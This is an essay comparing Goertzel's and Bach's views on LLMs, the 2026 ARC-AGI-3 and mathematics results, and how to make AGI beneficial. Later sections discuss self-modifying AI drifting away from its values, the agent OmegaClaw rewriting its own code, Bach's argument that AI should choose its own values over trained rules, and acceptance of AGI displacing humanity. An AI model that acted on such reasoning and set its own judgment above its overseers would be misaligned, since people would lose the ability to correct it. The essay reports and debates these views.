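He distinguishes "idiot-savant" AI, which has brilliant but isolated skills, from intelligence that develops. A child learns to see and grasp things before it learns to talk about them, and later abilities build on earlier ones. An LLM starts with the finished products of adult thought. This may explain why a model can describe a method correctly and then fail to carry it out, as GPT-4 often did in 2023. But developing differently doesn't necessarily make a system less capable.

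Bach has also worked at Liquid AI, a company that develops alternatives to the standard transformer. Its founders became known for networks in which an equation describes how each artificial neuron changes continuously over time, at a speed that depends on its input. Working on such networks suggests an interest in more efficient ways to learn, but it doesn't mean he thinks transformers can't reach AGI.

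Bach and Goertzel disagree more clearly about whether an AI needs a body. Bach has suggested that language may contain enough structure for a system to learn about the world without one, because only some arrangements of objects, colours and places fit all the different descriptions people give of the world. Goertzel thinks that linking words to a database is a weak substitute for linking them to patterns a system has found by acting in the world.

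An experiment that Goertzel cites gives Bach some support. Researchers showed a language model what a few words, such as "north" and "east", meant in a simple grid world, and it could then work out "south" and "west". The model had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid. Goertzel objects that directions and colours are unusually simple, and that most of the world has many more parts, with relations between them that text describes incompletely.

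Goertzel argues for a hybrid based on which component should integrate a system's knowledge. Bach is more concerned with how a system organises itself as it learns, and a neural network could meet his requirements without a separate logic engine or shared graph.

### Emergence and Turing-completeness

The section of the 2023 conversation on LLMs covered emergent properties and Turing-completeness. Goertzel gives his views on both in his paper from the previous month.

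An emergent property is behaviour of a whole system that is not obvious from its parts. Goertzel agreed that LLMs have such properties but thought they differed from those of human brains. When an LLM wrote a poem or tried to factor a number, it seemed to work quite differently from a person and usually to do worse. Only the worse performance counts directly against LLMs as a route to AGI, because Goertzel's own definition of AGI does not require a machine to think like a human.

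Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that self-attention, the mechanism LLMs use to relate words to one another, cannot handle some nested patterns unless the network grows with the length of the text. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing LLM becomes Turing-complete when it is given an external memory that it can read and write. A Turing-complete system can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Schuurmans didn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

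Schuurmans's result shows that the right set of prompts exists, because he designed it, but not that the model could have found it. To learn, a system must choose the right program from limited evidence, which is a different problem from running it.

A rule that turns ten yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer must cover 1,024 combinations of inputs. If a learner has seen the correct answers for 500 of them, 2⁵²⁴ rules still fit those answers. A Turing-complete machine could run any of these rules, but to pick the right one it needs a useful preference, such as for simple rules, and an efficient way to search. There are about 10³⁰ different programs 100 bits long, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years.

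Knowing whether LLMs are Turing-complete therefore cannot settle whether they lead to AGI. Goertzel notes that most of the practical tasks LLMs failed at in 2023 require much less than a universal computer.

### What the results of 2026 changed

ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, directly challenged closed-scope AI. It places an agent in an unfamiliar game on a 64-by-64 grid without explaining the rules or the goal. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a leading model was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July.

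In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its moves, and the standard one lets the model keep whatever notes it chooses. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 percent. On 96 percent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests.

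The two headline scores used different effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the one that preserves its reasoning, a gain of about 36 points. Preserving its reasoning also cut the cost from about $26,000 to about $17,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the other, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent.

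These scores undermine Goertzel's claim that LLMs can build good models only of worlds their training data covers thoroughly. Astra worked out the rules of new games, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, said this vindicated symbolic world models. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked. He expected it to do worse on open-ended tasks in the real world.

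Results in mathematics overturned Goertzel's doubts about long reasoning more decisively. OpenAI's models proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, and then produced a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. All three results go well beyond the PhD-level research that Goertzel doubted transformers would reach.

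His arithmetic about accumulating errors was correct, but a system can check its steps. Suppose again that each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, but that a checker catches every mistake and the system can make up to two more independent attempts at a failed step. The chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 36 percent to 99.8 percent. Mathematics suits this approach because software can check a proof. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee similar progress on business plans or novels, which have no equivalent checker.

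The proofs also weaken the claim that LLMs only recombine what they have read, though a system might solve a well-defined problem by exhaustive search without being good at inventing new questions. ARC Prize plans to test invention more directly with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. These results don't measure whether LLMs write dull poems.

Goertzel's criticisms about continual learning and goals still apply. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said that developers train a model and then freeze its weights, whereas a brain keeps changing as it works. One reason they freeze models is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites older knowledge. The harness that helped Astra preserved its reasoning during a game but did not change its weights. Astra also had to discover the aim of each game, which is different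 from developing its own goals and revising them over the years.

The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, examined Astra a week after its release. By then, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang had said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had said he personally thought so too. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, but 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools.

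The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A more powerful internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The distinction matters because the goal that Bach and Goertzel endorsed in 2012 requires a single general-purpose system that can learn many jobs.

### Do agents count as LLMs or hybrids?

Modern agents combine an LLM with memory, code and other tools, so supporters of both approaches can cite the agents' success as support. Changing only the software around a model can greatly improve its results. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Zeng and colleagues had unchanged models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33 to 95.35 percent, although the higher figure includes second attempts at games where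 the first had gone badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a smaller gain for the same model from retaining its reasoning and compressing its history.

Better models also made a large difference. Between July and September, the best score on ARC Prize's own evaluation rose from 7.78 to 62.7 percent, and Astra wrote symbolic rules without a harness like the one Zeng and colleagues built. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to advances in initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the jump was not necessarily due to size alone.

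Goertzel considers such systems partly hybrid. He told Shapira that leaked code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained 600,000 lines of "neural-symbolic hackery" around the LLM. That is good evidence against the strongest version of the scaling hypothesis, the claim that a larger network is enough to reach AGI.

It doesn't make his 2023 prediction correct, however. His definition at the time included LLMs with tools if the LLM did most of the coordinating, as it does in most of today's agents. In their paper on Hyperon a month later, Goertzel and colleagues predicted that human-level AGI would be beyond current LLMs "or anything centered on these". Memory and symbolic methods have helped agents, as Goertzel expected, but agents with an LLM at the centre have also achieved far more than he expected. They provide no evidence that a shared graph like Hyperon's would work better.

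### When they expect AGI

Goertzel told Shapira that he still expects human-level AGI in about 2029, though it could come as early as 2027 or as late as about 2032. His estimate, given before Astra's release, follows the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 projection of when computers would match the processing power of a brain, so it doesn't depend on whether LLMs or hybrids reach AGI first. He expects significantly superhuman AI within six to twelve months of human-level AGI.

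In the same interview he described LLMs as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that could plug into an AGI's main cognitive loop but not serve as its centre. He has been too optimistic before. Around 2007 he gave talks arguing that AGI was possible within ten years "if we really, really try", and he now says humanity didn't try until ChatGPT appeared.

Bach does not appear to have published a comparably specific date for AGI. In his February 2026 interview with Rutt, he focused on how minds and consciousness work. His openness to brute force is compatible with AGI arriving soon through LLMs, but is not a forecast of it.

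## Interviews, panels and essays: what would make AGI beneficial

Four months after the podcast released their 2023 conversation, Bach and Goertzel shared a panel at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City. The summit's *Agenda* lists it as "Software and Hardware Architectures for Beneficial AGI", with Goertzel as moderator and Bach as one of five panellists. No recording or account of what they said appears to be public.

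*From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024) describes a different panel, which included Bach and discussed whether traditional moral theories were a good starting point for dealing with AGI. The panellists reached no firm conclusion. In his keynote, Goertzel called for faster progress towards beneficial AGI, defences against its dangers, and decentralised control. Participants liked the words "defend" and "decentralize" but were unsure what they implied.

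Goertzel gave the fullest account of his position in 2026, and Bach gave his in 2023. Neither was responding to the other. AI changed a great deal in the three years between the two accounts, and Bach may have changed his mind.

### Goertzel: build AGI quickly, with no central owner

Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would turn up a dial that made every future AI breakthrough arrive in half the time. Goertzel said he would. He thinks his own group will reach AGI before the big companies, and that doubling everyone's speed would not change the order. He also thinks a world without AGI is dangerous, because nuclear weapons already exist, worse weapons are coming, and he doesn't trust some of the leaders who control them. Finally, he argues that AGI could cure diseases, so more people would die if it were delayed.

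Shapira pointed out that this depends on the size of the other dangers. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that AGI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if people build it now and 5 percent after ten more years of safety work, and that it ends all other dangers once it exists. If those other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, waiting raises humanity's chance of survival from 90 to 93 percent. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, waiting lowers it to 86 percent. Goertzel thinks nobody can estimate the real numbers, and when Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he joked that it was π percent. But if nobody can estimate the risks, nobody can use them to justify building AGI sooner either.

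Goertzel worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He fears that a few national leaders would each control an AGI and let it modify itself as fast as possible to keep up with the others. He would rather have many groups around the world working on AGI. He expects superintelligences to later form a "mindplex", which would be more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind. He expects this because he thinks agents who share ideas freely can solve more problems than those who hide them.

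Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, gives the technical case for decentralisation. His first goal is "acatastrophe", which means that AGI never destroys or egregiously harms humanity, even if some of its values seem strange to us. He argues that the safest way to get there depends on seven questions, and he answers each for Hyperon running on a decentralised network:

| Question | Goertzel's answer |
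|---|---|
| Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can monitor? | No, Hyperon can run on scattered, ordinary machines |
| Can people see what it is doing? | Yes, they can read its chains of reasoning and search its knowledge graph |
| Will it improve itself gradually or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but readable changes are easier to follow at any speed |
| Can someone take a copy and use it alone? | They can copy the code but not the network of agents, knowledge and reputations |
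| Will the network stay ahead of a copy? | Yes, because it improves faster as more people join |
| Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | It varies, and no design can call back a released virus |
| Who governs it, and are they competent and well-meaning? | A collective with constitutional limits and influence weighted by reputation |

The first answer is central to Goertzel's disagreement with Anthropic, which wants AI companies to have the option of a verified pause. He objects that inspectors could verify a pause only if AGI required large, visible computing centres. But his own project, Hyperon, aims to remove that requirement, so someone who wants to keep a pause possible could treat his argument as a reason not to build Hyperon.

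The second answer is also only partly true of Goertzel's current software. His team's experimental agent, OmegaClaw, combines Hyperon's symbolic memory with a standard LLM. He calls the network design behind LLMs "pretty much a black box", so people can read OmegaClaw's records but can't inspect everything that produced them.

He admits three weaknesses. A copy with a tenth of the network's intelligence might still help terrorists design a bioweapon, a state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and rich participants might take over its governance. The bioweapon problem is the hardest, because defenders must be ready for every kind of attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Goertzel replies that secrecy at large companies does not protect reliably either, because spies can steal their work.

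### Raising an AGI, and the orthogonality thesis

Goertzel told Shapira that making an AGI compassionate is no harder than other major engineering projects. He compared it to raising his five children. A child is born with the capacity for compassion and needs a loving upbringing to develop it. An AGI would need a design built around motivation, with helping others among its top goals. People would then "raise" it by working with it on useful projects.

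Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion was built in. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because engineers would have to build in the compassion that children get from evolution. OmegaClaw, which can rewrite its own code while talking to a user, shows some of the difficulty. It has misunderstood what users wanted and has occasionally disabled itself with a bad change, so it now tests changes on a clone first. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, Goertzel's team had not yet added the goal system meant to make OmegaClaw compassionate.

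According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligence would not necessarily be kind. Goertzel called this "a very dishonest and misleading idea". Shapira then separated three claims:

1. At least one possible AI combines extreme intelligence with terrible values.
2. Such AIs are common among all possible AIs.
3. People will actually build one.

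Goertzel thinks the first claim is probably true and is unsure about the second, but he thinks only the third matters. In his view, a mind's goals develop together with the rest of it, and engineers don't pick minds at random. He said a random child might not love him, but he raised his own children in a particular way.

This is a good answer to arguments about random minds, but it doesn't show that people will build a kind one. Goertzel fears that companies and governments will build AGI for profit or power. He has tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI with bad values would eventually become compassionate. He does have a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate. He compares this to an attractor basin, which works like a valley where a ball that starts inside rolls to the bottom. The argument doesn't cover an AGI that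 doesn't start out compassionate.

Shapira objected that AIs and people share one world, so an AI that keeps getting better at achieving its goals could prevent people from achieving theirs. Goertzel called this view of the universe "childish". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter at tag, but that is not what his life is about. His reply doesn't remove the danger, because a powerful agent can do harm without caring about winning, just as people have driven many species to extinction without deliberately competing with them.

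Shapira's strongest objection was that an AGI able to modify itself might write a successor with different values, and that the early versions might settle on values that are terrible for people. Goertzel partly agreed. He thinks a superintelligence could simulate the effects of a change before making it and reject any change that would damage its goals. But a system barely at human level could not simulate enough of the world to do this. Goertzel has no proof that such a system's goals would stay stable, partly because nobody has a formal model of the human world in which to prove this.

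Small risks add up here as they do in long chains of reasoning. If, for example, each change had a 1 percent chance of corrupting an AGI's goals, the goals would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 independent changes. Testing changes on a clone first would raise that to 90 percent if the tests caught nine out of ten bad ones. The problem would be worst in the period that Goertzel already considers the most dangerous. He hopes that an early AGI would upgrade itself slowly, but a race between rival groups would make that harder.

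### Bach: align AGI with the longest game

Bach doesn't think AGI should be aligned with people as they are now. In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he called humans a transient, egotistical and stupid species. He wants AGI to align with the agent that plays the longest possible game, meaning one whose choices keep conscious agency and complexity going as far into the future as possible. He calls this agent God, after Thomas Aquinas's idea of God as the best possible agent. In his view, a god is a model of a shared agent that exists in many brains at once and acts through the people who serve it, not a supernatural being.

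Bach explained the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, betrayal always pays better. But suppose there is a chance *p* of another round after each one, and a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. The expected totals are then:

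- always cooperating: 3 / (1 − *p*)
- betraying from the start: 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

Cooperation scores higher than betrayal whenever *p* is above one half. When *p* is 90 percent, cooperation earns 30 points and betrayal earns 14. Bach concludes that agents who expect to deal with each other forever should basically never betray each other.

The interviewer objected that people die, so their game is finite. Bach answered that the purpose of a life is to carry agency into the future, for example through children. A bigger problem is that cooperation is worthwhile in this game only because the other player can retaliate. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from people and could play a very long game with other AIs instead. Bach also used cats as an example of autonomous minds that cooperate with us. He said they do so because they would otherwise have to find their own food, but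 a superintelligence might not need people for anything.

Bach and Goertzel both think values must grow through experience, but Goertzel would build in compassion as a starting goal. Bach thinks an AI should understand how values arise from its circumstances and then work out for itself what to value. He objects to training that simply rewards a model for following rules and punishes it for breaking them, because a person who behaves well only to avoid punishment doesn't understand why anything is wrong. He is a vegetarian but wouldn't punish his children for eating meat, because he wants them to understand what their choice implies.

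His approach gives an AI more freedom to reach conclusions that people dislike. Bach accepts this only for the right kind of AI, which he said people were not building in 2023. He suggested starting with something small, perhaps as intelligent as a cat, under safety rules like those in biotechnology.

### Connor Leahy's objection

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Bach on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) in June 2023. According to the summary in MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), Bach argued that people and AGI could live together if they developed a shared purpose. The Inside View's host later read Bach a response from Leahy, who agreed that it would be good if everyone had an AGI that shared human values, but said this "doesn't happen by magic". Leahy said that somebody has to work out how to build such an AGI, and that Bach will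 die if nobody does.

Bach told the host that he expects to die within about 30 years anyway. This doesn't address Leahy's worry, which was that everyone would die. Human extinction would also end the chain of generations that Bach says gives a human life its purpose. Bach then agreed that good AGI wouldn't come about on its own. He said the most important safety research was on making AI able to share purposes with people, and that nobody was doing it. He thinks this requires conscious AI, in line with his theory of what consciousness does. He and Leahy agreed that the problem needed work but disagreed about what kind.

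They also disagreed about where morality comes from. Bach took Leahy to be saying that he simply prefers that he and his mother don't suffer or die, and that this preference needs no further justification. Bach replied that people can change what they want. For example, parents learn to want to take their children to the dentist, whatever they feel about dentists. The host thought Bach had oversimplified Leahy's view. As he understood it, Leahy was using the preference to test moral theories, and any theory that recommended sacrificing his mother had to be wrong. Bach's example doesn't refute that, because the parent still starts from a wish for the child to be healthy.

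### May AGI replace humanity?

The chapter titles for the last part of the 2023 conversation list the future of AGI, intelligent species after human extinction, and a cosmic mind, but don't include either man's conclusions. The topic list in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026) includes a similar question, whether superintelligences will merge into a single cosmic agent, also without an answer.

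Bach was clearer in his 2023 interview with The Inside View. He compared industrial humanity to a swarm of locusts that eats everything it can, and said our species will die out by default. He expects smarter species to follow us, whatever the reason for our extinction. He thought it possible but not very likely that AGI would deliberately wipe out humanity. He compared AGI to photosynthesis, which displaced much of the life that came before it but made animals possible. The host replied that if photosynthesis had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, the bacteria would be wise not to try it.

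Bach had written on Twitter that he didn't want to die but wanted even more for our "mind children" to live. When the host asked whether he cared more about them than about his own children, he said he cared about all his children. The word "equally" in the interview's heading is the host's. The host also asked whether he would let his family die so that a thousand AGIs could live, and Bach answered with the photosynthesis comparison instead of a yes or no. He said he could imagine dying for an artificial mind if it was interesting enough. He clearly thinks artificial minds can matter morally, but he hasn't said how to weigh their lives against human ones.

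Goertzel has mixed feelings about AGI replacing humanity. As a philosopher he accepts that species rise and fall, but as a father and grandfather he very much wants humanity to continue. He therefore makes consent the test. He would call it a catastrophe if AGI replaced people by force, however magnificent the AGI was, but not if people chose over generations to upload their minds and become something else. Bach did not draw this distinction in the 2023 interview, though he too found it acceptable for humanity to evolve gradually into something unrecognisable. Goertzel's test would be hard to apply if some people wanted to change and others didn't, since the first group's choice could transform the world for everyone.

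### Whether to slow down, and who should build AGI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks had time to catch up. Goertzel (2026) responded within days in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He agreed that there were real risks and that companies were not being careful enough, but he thought their sincere worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism.

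Goertzel explained this by arguing that people evolved both selfish and group-minded impulses, that life in large societies makes the two harder to reconcile, and that people tell themselves flattering stories about how well they manage it. He thinks evil comes from an imbalance between protecting oneself and growing into something new, and that competition for limited resources can push any person, company or country into it. He doesn't conclude that the leaders of AI companies are bad people. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for the right people and simply trust them with AGI.

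This analysis doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea, since a policy can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right. Goertzel admits that his theory applies to him as well, and he has a competing AGI project to promote. His argument that nobody could enforce a pause is a stronger objection.

Bach also opposed slowing down in 2023. He asked The Inside View's host when delay had ever improved anything, and said that AI research was still too slow. He argued that cars and the internet became safer because people fixed problems as they appeared. He feared that early regulation would block useful AI without stopping dangerous AI, and he wanted every new law to lapse unless it achieved a measurable benefit by a set date. Fixing problems as they appear works when society can survive the first mistakes, which people like Leahy doubt it could with AGI. Bach was not responding to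 Amodei's proposal, which came three years later.

Bach is much less definite than Goertzel about who should build AGI. He told the host that open-source and company software act as a check on each other, and that both are needed. But he thought open publication was a bad idea for dangerous pathogens, and when the host asked about open-source AI as intelligent as a person, he said he didn't have an opinion yet.
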